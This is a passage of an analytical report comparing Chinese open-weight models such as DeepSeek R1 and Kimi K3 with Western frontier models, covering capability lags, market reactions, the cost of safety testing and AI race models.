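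GPT-4 provides a rough check that does not depend on Anthropic's costs. Taboga cites the Stanford AI Index, which estimated the computing cost of GPT-4's training at $79 million. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training it 218 days before release, in August 2022. If costs fell fourfold each year, that cost would drop by a factor of 25 over the 28 months to December 2024, to about $3.1 million. DeepSeek spent somewhat more than that and got a somewhat better model, which also looks consistent with the trend.

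By contrast, the same index puts the computing cost of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million, about 30 times V3's. Meta had released that model in July 2024, only five months before V3, and it scored 86 on SemiAnalysis's scale. If costs fell fourfold a year, five months would explain a factor of about two. Some of the remaining difference came from Llama's design, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses. Anyone who judged the cost of a strong open-weight model by Meta's therefore had good reason to be surprised. It is fair to conclude that DeepSeek had caught up with the most efficient American developers and was far more efficient than Meta.

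R1's API price was further from any trend than V3's training cost, which was close to what specialists might have predicted. At the tenfold yearly fall that Lehane cited, a model's price would have dropped by a little over half in the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. But DeepSeek's price was 27 times lower, so customers saw a much larger drop than they would have at that rate.

### How close R1 came to o1

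In the scores that Taboga compares, R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and science and was clearly ahead of the general-purpose models then in wide use. Even the experimental R1-Zero had scored slightly higher than o1 on the 2024 AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero reached 86.7% when the team took its most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem.

The developers reported these results themselves, on problems whose answers a program can check, which is where reinforcement learning of this kind helps most. Cloutier and colleagues used a broader set of tests that included AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert-level questions. On their scale, where the best result on each test counts as 100, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. Llama 2, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier in 2023, had been 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. R1 did not quite match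 o1, but no open-weight model had come so close to a new kind of system so early.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind proprietary models. He counts from the release of the first proprietary model that scored at least as high as R1 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to the day R1's weights became public. OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days earlier, so on this index o1-preview had already matched or beaten R1, and DeepSeek had yet to match the full o1.

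Cloutier and colleagues estimate the lead at 8.5 months, counting until an open-weight model had completely closed the original gap, which an updated R1 did in May 2025. Their estimate is close to Amodei's for V3, while Sacks's range of three to six months fits Raschka's measure, so people could cite an estimate to make the lead sound either short or long.

### The lag from 2025 to late 2026

Most of the later measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because most of the leading open-weight models after R1 came from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). In December 2026, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

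Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of hacking and cyber defence, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate index for those skills to assess where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 stands.

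| Date | Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Raschka | R1, general ability | 130 days |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Leading open-weight models, cyber | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average, general ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average since January, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
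| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its weights' release | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

The general lag changed little in almost two years. It was a little over four months at R1's release and about three in December 2026, and it swings by weeks as each side releases models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month because no open-weight model had improved on it. The 64-day figure would be 52 if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began offering the model through its API, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. An earlier open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, had come closer than R1. It was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, by Raschka's count.

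Other measures give less stable results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models' lag was smallest around R1's release. It estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train for a public test by building practice tasks that closely resemble it, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight developers have matched each new kind of model in about half the time they took to match the one before. They still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests.

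A short lag may also depend partly on the leader. A developer can follow closely by training on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation, but this requires another developer to be ahead. According to Taboga, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga describes the accusations as contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data in K3.

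Taboga also doubts that distillation transfers everything. A copied model learns from situations the original encountered, not from those its own mistakes lead to. If it has a 1% chance of straying at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in 100 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and it may not have learned how to recover. This could make a copied model look better on short tests than on long tasks. He treats the question as open.

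This record supports half of the premise from which Sacks and Lehane argued. Measured by public releases, the Western lead has been a matter of months, but on the general indices it has not shrunk steadily since January 2025, and no Chinese model had taken a lasting lead by December 2026. Amodei's forecast that rising spending would soon leave fewer competitors in reasoning models is not much better supported, since Chinese developers have kept pace on the same indices, though the private tests fit his forecast better. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which none of the measures can detect.

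### What happened to share prices

American shares fell a week after R1's release. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, places the main reaction between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and early adoption figures had circulated. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) treats 27 January as the day mainstream attention peaked.

DeepSeek's most famous figure had been public for a month, and much of the new information that week was about how many people were downloading the app and talking about it. Investors may have sensibly waited for outsiders to test DeepSeek's claims, but their delay also fits the view that R1 changed perceptions more than it changed the technology.

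Taboga compares closing prices on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January, one trading day apart. Nvidia lost 17.0%, or about $589 billion, a record at the time. The SOX, an index of American-listed chip companies, lost 9.1%, while the S&P 500, which covers the largest American companies, lost 1.5%. Nvidia rose about 9% the next day, according to Mok, recovering a little under half of the loss.

He then compares these falls with the reaction to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. He measures the K3 reaction over the two trading days from 15 to 17 July.

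| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but in January 2025 the losses were mostly among chipmakers and companies that equip data centres. Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about how much computing power AI needs. If a company could train and run a top model for a fraction of the expected cost, forecasts of chip sales were too high.

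K3 gave no such signal. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That was about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but K3 wrote unusually long answers, so running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less with K3 ($2,437) than with Sol ($3,443). K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compares. He suggests that investors saw Moonshot as one more company selling a top model at roughly the going rate. That was worst for other Chinese labs with little else to sell, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have other large businesses, lost little.

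Taboga does not claim that either release caused the falls. Both periods overlapped with earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the US and Iran had escalated again. Other news may have deepened the falls or partly offset them, so he warns against treating the figures even as upper limits on the models' effect.

A formal event study would try to remove the general movement of the market:

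$$\text{abnormal return} = R_{\text{Nvidia}} - (\alpha + \beta R_{\text{market}})$$

*R* is the percentage change in price over the window. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier, ordinary trading days, and β measures how strongly Nvidia's shares usually move with the market. If β were 2 and α close to zero, the 1.5% fall in the S&P 500 would account for 3 of the 17 percentage points Nvidia lost, leaving 14 to explain. Taboga reports unadjusted changes. Adjusting them would be awkward anyway, because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the S&P 500 and its own fall pulled the index down. Still, Nvidia's 17% loss in a day was so much larger than the market's fall that R1 was almost certainly the main cause. The smaller movements, such as Microsoft's 2.1%, are much harder to interpret.

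The comparison with K3 undermines the common use of Nvidia's fall as a measure of how close China had come. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis ranking at its release, but Nvidia's shares lost barely a quarter as much as they had after R1. In January, investors were mainly reacting to a change in how much computing they expected AI to require. An American model with the same published costs as R1 might well have caused a similar fall.

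Share prices provide very little evidence for the debate over safety restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose caution was in dispute, had no publicly traded shares in January 2025. Shares in Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, rose slightly, while shares in Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, fell slightly. Even a large fall would not have shown that long safety tests were to blame, since a cheaper competitor hurts companies whether or not they are careful.

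Share prices also reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so they reflect the harm its products may do to other people only if investors expect the company to pay for it. A lab that dropped its safety tests might become more valuable because it could release models sooner, even though the models would be more dangerous. A rise in its share price would therefore be weak evidence that the decision was wise.

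### Chip sales and model use after R1

The belief behind Nvidia's fall turned out to be wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. Cheaper models led people to use AI more, and reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) needed more tokens for each task. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for this pattern, in which people often consume more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. Amodei had found the share price fall "baffling" because he expected companies to put any savings into better models. We cannot determine from these figures how many chips Nvidia would have sold without DeepSeek's methods, but efficiency had not made chips unnecessary.

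Taboga also tracks which models developers used, with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to models from many companies. The columns for American companies cover closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four American labs, trillion tokens | American labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
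| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the year after R1's release, the four labs lost two points of market share while use of their models grew more than thirteenfold. R1 did not drive these customers away, whatever its effect on confidence. Cloutier and colleagues go further, writing that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it is consistent with how little the American share moved.

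The four labs' share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 62% to 23% in the first half of 2026. Developers' use of the labs' models almost tripled between January and July, but their use of all other models grew about 15-fold. Some of the drop may have been temporary, because the week measured in July began only four days after Moonshot released K3. OpenRouter also makes it unusually easy to switch models, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

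A lab's share of tokens can also differ from its share of revenue. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models on OpenRouter cost $1.86 per million tokens on average in mid-2025, compared with $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held and all the other traffic went to open models, the American labs' 23% of tokens would have brought in about 70% of the revenue.

These figures count against the claim that restraint had already hurt American labs by January 2025. If American caution had given DeepSeek a decisive opening, the four labs should have lost ground soon after R1, but they did not lose much for at least a year. A defender of the claim could reply that R1 was an early warning and that the losses of 2026 confirmed it. By then, customers were moving to open-weight models, and the American labs' most capable models remained closed.

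Withholding weights may have contributed to those losses, since a company that wants to run a model on its own machines cannot choose a closed one. But the open models were also several times cheaper, and Taboga's account of companies that switched is mostly about saving money. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Matching DeepSeek's price might have done more to keep Lindy as a customer than releasing Claude's weights.

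## Whether safety precautions had cost Western labs their lead

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. This is the best-documented case of a Western lab holding back a frontier model partly for safety, so it is useful for estimating how much of their lead Western labs lost to safety precautions, which Sacks and Lehane did not measure.

### Time spent on testing

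OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes to the model. In August 2022 the company began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour in early versions. It then retrained the model in response to their findings.

OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 would start a race in which developers lowered their safety standards, and gave this as one reason for waiting. Forecasters it consulted predicted that delaying another six months and launching more quietly would each reduce this risk. OpenAI released the model without the extra delay. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) acknowledged that future systems might need more than six months of safety work before release.

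Caution explains only part of that time. OpenAI has also described it as six months of post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, get facts right and refuse dangerous requests. Work on factual errors raised GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from about 30% to about 60%. The team also tried to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. A company indifferent to safety would still have wanted much of this work done before selling the model.

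By 2024 OpenAI was reportedly allowing much less time for safety testing. According to Windows Central, an unnamed source said the company had invited staff to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety team ran its tests. If that is right, six months of testing had stopped being normal well before R1's release.

The testing period for o1 is harder to establish. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it also published scores for the full o1, which solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 45% for the preview. OpenAI released the full model 84 days later. The company had said in September that it was still doing product work to make the model as easy to use as its existing ones.

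The American and British safety institutes tested o1 before its release, but NIST says only that they had a "limited period" of access. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version and had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. OpenAI was evidently still finishing the model during the tests. The institutes thought more time would have allowed clearer conclusions, which suggests that the tests had to fit the release schedule.

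If OpenAI spent all 84 days on safety work, skipping that work would have let it release the full o1 model 130 days before R1 instead of 46. That would be a serious loss for a company with so short a lead, but there is little reason to think safety took up all of that time. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told GZERO Media (2024) that o1-preview's reasoning still felt very early. He thought OpenAI timed its release to help raise money at a higher valuation, reportedly around $150 billion. On his account, commercial pressure was already bringing releases forward.

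### Delayed releases and delayed research

A lab can hold back a model without slowing its research. Suppose it finishes a model in month 0 and tests it until month 6, when it releases it. A rival finishes and releases an equally good model in month 8. Judging by release dates, the lab leads by two months, but it had the capability eight months before its rival:

$$\text{public lead} = \text{actual lead} - \text{time held back} = 8 - 6 = 2$$

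Whether testing reduces the actual lead depends on how much research the lab continues during those six months. Suppose the next model needs 12 months of work. If researchers start in month 0 and testing takes none of their time or chips, they finish in month 12. If testing takes a tenth of the lab's research capacity for six months, they finish about 18 days late. If all research stops until the release, they finish in month 18.

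OpenAI kept using GPT-4 in the months before releasing it. The company had the model grade answers during GPT-4's safety training, rewarding proper refusals of harmful requests. It also had GPT-4 find and rewrite factual errors in its own answers, then trained on the corrections. OpenAI was therefore learning from the model and using it as a research tool before the public could.

Delaying a model's release still hinders research somewhat. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on prompts from consenting users of its earlier models and on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. A model that nobody outside the company can use provides no such feedback and earns no money to fund the next one.

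But an early release also lets rivals study the model sooner. Suppose the rival in the example needed to see the lab's product and then took two months to reproduce it. If the lab had released its model in month 0, the rival would have matched it in month 2. The public lead would have been two months with or without the testing, and releasing early would have shortened the lab's actual lead by six months. DeepSeek probably benefited from learning in September 2024 that OpenAI's approach worked, so an earlier announcement might also have led to an earlier R1.

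OpenAI's lead may have been much longer than 130 days. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project* recounts a November 2023 report in The Information that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough called Q*. The new model could reportedly solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. If Q* was an early step towards o1, OpenAI had the central idea about 14 months before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI still had to turn that idea into a finished model, and the reports do not show how much of the ten months before o1-preview went on research and how much on safety.

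### The law in January 2025

When DeepSeek released R1, no American or European AI safety law required developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. It did not require a licence or a waiting period. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. CIO Dive reports that Trump considered the duty to submit safety test results too burdensome and harmful to innovation.

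The Commerce Department had been trying to turn the reporting duty into a regular system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a draft rule on 9 September 2024, but the department had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The rule would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and very large computing clusters.

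Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one-thirtieth of that threshold. An American company could have trained the same model without having to report it under the draft rule. The 2,048-chip cluster used for training would also have been far too small to require reporting. Larger American labs would have had to file quarterly reports, but this would not have stopped them from training or releasing models.

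California's SB 1047 would have gone further. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so these duties never took effect.

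The EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until 2 August 2025. From then on, developers had to document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most capable models also had to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies may have paid lawyers to help them prepare before the duties applied.

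Western labs faced no compulsory review before release in January 2025, but such a rule could have shortened their lead significantly. In 2026, according to CIO Dive, technology executives and some of Trump's advisers objected to a proposed review period of up to 90 days, about two-thirds of the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

### Withheld weights and hidden reasoning

Keeping weights private or showing users only a summary of a model's reasoning takes a lab no extra time. The likely drawbacks are lost customers and less help from outside developers. These precautions can also protect a lab's lead by making its model harder to copy.

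Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. A well-funded competitor might steal the weights, train on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Small organisations often have none of these options. Withholding weights may therefore exclude many potential users while doing less to stop a company like DeepSeek.

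Commey is mainly concerned with whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release. For each group, his model estimates how much capability an immediate release would add by time *t*, compared with withholding the weights:

$$\Delta C = q e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate at which its members find substitutes. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year. After one year, 61% of them would have a substitute even without the release, so release adds on average only 39% of *q*. Defenders find substitutes more slowly, at 0.70 a year, so release adds 50% for them. If a rival's open-weight model cut the attackers' average wait for a substitute to four months, their λ would be 3, and release would add only 5% of *q* after one year.

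On these assumptions, withholding weights protects much less once a rival publishes a comparable model. But Commey does not conclude that labs should always publish. Casual attackers may have almost no other way to get a powerful model, so releasing one could give them nearly all of its usefulness. Developers also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Before R1, businesses that wanted to run their own models could already use open-weight models from Western companies, including Meta's Llama and Mistral's models, which CSIS listed alongside R1. But none of these Western models was equivalent to o1, and DeepSeek filled that gap. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) argued that R1's free licence made it easier for organisations with little money or infrastructure to build AI applications.

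The best numerical evidence that safety precautions reduced adoption is the four American labs' loss of OpenRouter traffic in 2026. However, that loss came a year after R1, and the labs' higher prices may have contributed as much as their precautions did.

Hiding o1's chain of thought probably did more to protect OpenAI's lead than to reduce it. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, points out that rivals can train a smaller model on a stronger model's written reasoning, which is harder when that reasoning is hidden. DeepSeek showed how useful such text can be by training six smaller models on R1's output. But it did not need o1's chains to develop the basic method, because R1-Zero learned to reason from problems with checkable answers. OpenAI may therefore have denied DeepSeek a shortcut without preventing it from developing a reasoning model another way.

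OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by having the model include useful ideas from the reasoning in its final answer. If Amodei was right that readable reasoning drew people to R1, hiding it also made OpenAI's model less interesting to the public.

The table sets out what each precaution appears to have cost by January 2025.

| Precaution | Known delay | Other likely cost |
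|---|---|---|
| Testing GPT-4 | About six months, including product work | Later revenue and user feedback |
| Testing o1 | Length unknown; OpenAI released it 84 days after publishing its scores | Later revenue and user feedback |
| Binding rules | No required wait | Reports and legal preparation |
| Withheld weights | None | Customers who wanted to run their own models |
| Hidden chains of thought | None | Some users' interest |
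| Pause commitments | No publicly announced pause | Little until a lab has to keep the promise |

### Other explanations for the narrow gap

DeepSeek had several advantages that owed little or nothing to Western caution, including access to research that other companies had shared. EUISS notes that DeepSeek built on work by American firms, particularly Meta's Llama models, and concludes that the company could not have succeeded without American research and hardware. More secrecy might have preserved a longer Western lead, but American developers would also have lost the benefit of shared research.

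DeepSeek also had very good engineers. Amodei singled out their handling of the key-value cache, which stores earlier calculations so that a model does not have to repeat them for every new token. He also thought they had taken the mixture-of-experts design further than anyone before. EUISS saw this efficiency as a response to the chip shortage. Amodei disagreed that export controls were the main cause, because he did not think DeepSeek faced substantially tighter limits on resources than American AI companies did. On either view, shorter safety tests at OpenAI would not have changed what DeepSeek's engineers were able to do.

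The timing of chip controls also helped DeepSeek, if Amodei was right that the company received its H800s before the US banned their sale to China in October 2023. An earlier ban might have slowed DeepSeek, which supports his case for stricter controls on China but does not suggest that American labs should have tested less.

Amodei's point about the early stage of reasoning training probably best explains the short gap. CSIS reported that three other Chinese labs announced models around the same time and claimed that they matched or beat o1 on important tests. It suspected that the Chinese government had coordinated the announcements but gave no evidence. A simpler explanation is that the new technique was still cheap enough for several companies to use.

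Distillation is the most disputed explanation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, and Amodei declined to take a position on such reports. In the later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that web pages used to train V3 contained many of these answers, but say they did not include them deliberately. V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models even if nobody at DeepSeek set out to copy them. R1-Zero's training shows that reinforcement learning added a great deal, but it cannot show how much the base model had already gained from other companies' output.

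If distillation mattered, OpenAI lost ground partly because it made its models available to the public. To prevent distillation, it would have had to restrict access further or detect suspicious accounts sooner. Releasing models earlier, with less testing, would have given a rival more time to collect the models' answers.

### What the labs' records could settle

To measure how much safety testing slowed a lab, an outsider would need to know when the lab finished each model, when it could have released the model without the safety work, and when it did release it. The outsider could use staff schedules and computing records to check whether testing delayed the next training run. Even then, they would have to separate safety work from improvements that customers wanted anyway.

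Records of decisions about weights would also help, since a lab might have kept a model closed because it feared misuse, wanted to charge for access, or both. Lost sales to customers who asked for downloadable weights would give a better estimate of the cost of keeping weights closed than overall market share would. To assess distillation, investigators would need OpenAI's account logs and DeepSeek's training data.

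Public release dates may become even less informative about which lab is ahead. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought labs would train a large model, keep it private to prevent distillation, and sell cheaper models trained on its output. Such a lab could be far ahead even if its public products looked only slightly better than a rival's.

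OpenAI had many of these records when Lehane wrote to the White House, and he had good reason to mention a serious delay. He did not mention one, which is some evidence against the claim that the company lost its lead because of testing. But OpenAI also had reason to keep such information private, since it would have revealed how far ahead its unreleased models were.

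## How a belief about a rival's progress can lower safety

R1 could have made Western labs less careful even if their earlier precautions had put them at no disadvantage. A lab decides how long to test a model partly by guessing how close its rivals are, and it can revise that guess overnight even if its own research hasn't changed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this kind of decision in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

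### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

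Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

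The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it stops at that limit:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and their figure for average risk agrees with it. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum μ, two teams are μ/3 apart on average. As long as μ is below *e*, the average chance of disaster should then be 1 − μ/(3*e*), which is what their general formula gives for two teams.

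If *e* is 0.8 and both teams put the lead at 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75. If their shared estimate falls to 0.2, the leader chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 75%. If the leader stayed at 0.75, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.55, and it would much prefer that to losing, which has an expected payoff of 0.15.

### When the belief is wrong

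Armstrong and colleagues assume that any information teams have about each other's capabilities is correct, and that nobody learns anything new during the race. They do not extend their result to revised or mistaken beliefs, but the extension is natural because a team can act only on what it believes.

The table keeps *e* at 0.8 and assumes that the follower knows the actual lead and correctly anticipates the leader's choice.

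| Actual lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Leader | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Follower | About 45% |

In the second row, a false alarm triples the risk. The follower has made no progress and could not have won, but the leader has given up most of its precautions anyway. A lab could have reacted to R1 this way even if Amodei was right that DeepSeek's progress was merely on trend.

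The last row is close to what Sacks feared. The leader takes more care than its real lead allows and loses, so its expected payoff is 0.11 instead of the 0.25 it would get with an accurate estimate. Everyone outside the race is better off, however, because the follower can win without cutting its safety as far. Correcting the leader's estimate can therefore help the leader and still make a disaster more likely, so R1 could have reduced safety even if Western labs understood it correctly.

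### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with *e* set to 0.8. When μ is higher, capability differences matter more and skimping on safety helps a team relatively less.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
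|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 63% | 80% | 27% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% | 35% | 60% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that cuts safety without knowing whether it is ahead may cause a disaster in a race it was going to win. μ and *e* determine whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, while teams that know everyone's take them when the race is close.

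R1 moved Western labs from something like the second row towards the third, because DeepSeek published its weights and much of its method. But the table's percentages are averages over every lead that might be revealed, and R1 revealed a fairly short lead. At a lead of 0.2, for example, the risk is 75%, compared with the two-team average of 59%.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms raises risk, because it shifts resources from safety to speed.

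When every team's capability is known, extra teams matter because they make it more likely that the second-place team is close behind the leader. This is a problem for any account in which R1 frightened OpenAI, because OpenAI's nearest rivals may well have been Google and Anthropic. If they were, DeepSeek's arrival did not shorten OpenAI's lead over the second-place team.

DeepSeek could still have mattered if OpenAI thought it was more hostile than its American rivals. The follower's enmity, *e*, limits the leader's safety level, because the leader has to consider how much risk the follower would take to avoid losing. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity but suggest varying it as a refinement. If an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.6 behind with an enmity of 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5 against the first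 and 0.75 against the second, so it chooses 0.5. If it then learns that the Chinese rival is only 0.2 behind, it has to drop to 0.25. But if the American rival's enmity were also 0.8, the leader would already have been at 0.125, and learning of the Chinese rival's progress would not have changed its safety level.

### Luck and the chance to wait

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Team *i*'s chance of beating team *j* becomes

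$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_i - k_j))}$$

where *k* is a team's score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a team wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e*, as in the original.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by more. They also find that the warning about information holds only in highly decisive races, where *m* is above about 6 in their main example. Below that, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

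R1 could also have affected safety by making the results of effort seem more predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when people understand how effort turns into results, for instance when a new technology builds on an existing one. DeepSeek showed that a fairly simple recipe produced a strong reasoning model. A lab that had thought of such models as a gamble might have concluded that a little more speed would reliably bring better results, whatever it believed about its lead.

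In one historical case, the US seriously overestimated a rival. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The US built its own quickly. When it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The US still went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965. The case shows that a false belief can speed up a race, and that the race can continue after the error is discovered. It is weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles is different from testing them less.

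Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Sputnik as a case in which a public demonstration revealed a close race. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet launch, and the US had a satellite in orbit about four months later. R1 was also public, but people could still make a mistake like the Air Force's, since nobody outside the labs could compare R1 with the labs' unreleased models.

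A shorter lead can make a race more or less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which competitors can wait until they understand a technology better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, risk rises when the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble to get ahead, and risk falls once it has drawn level. On this model, a capable and hostile DeepSeek would have been more dangerous slightly behind its rivals than level with them.

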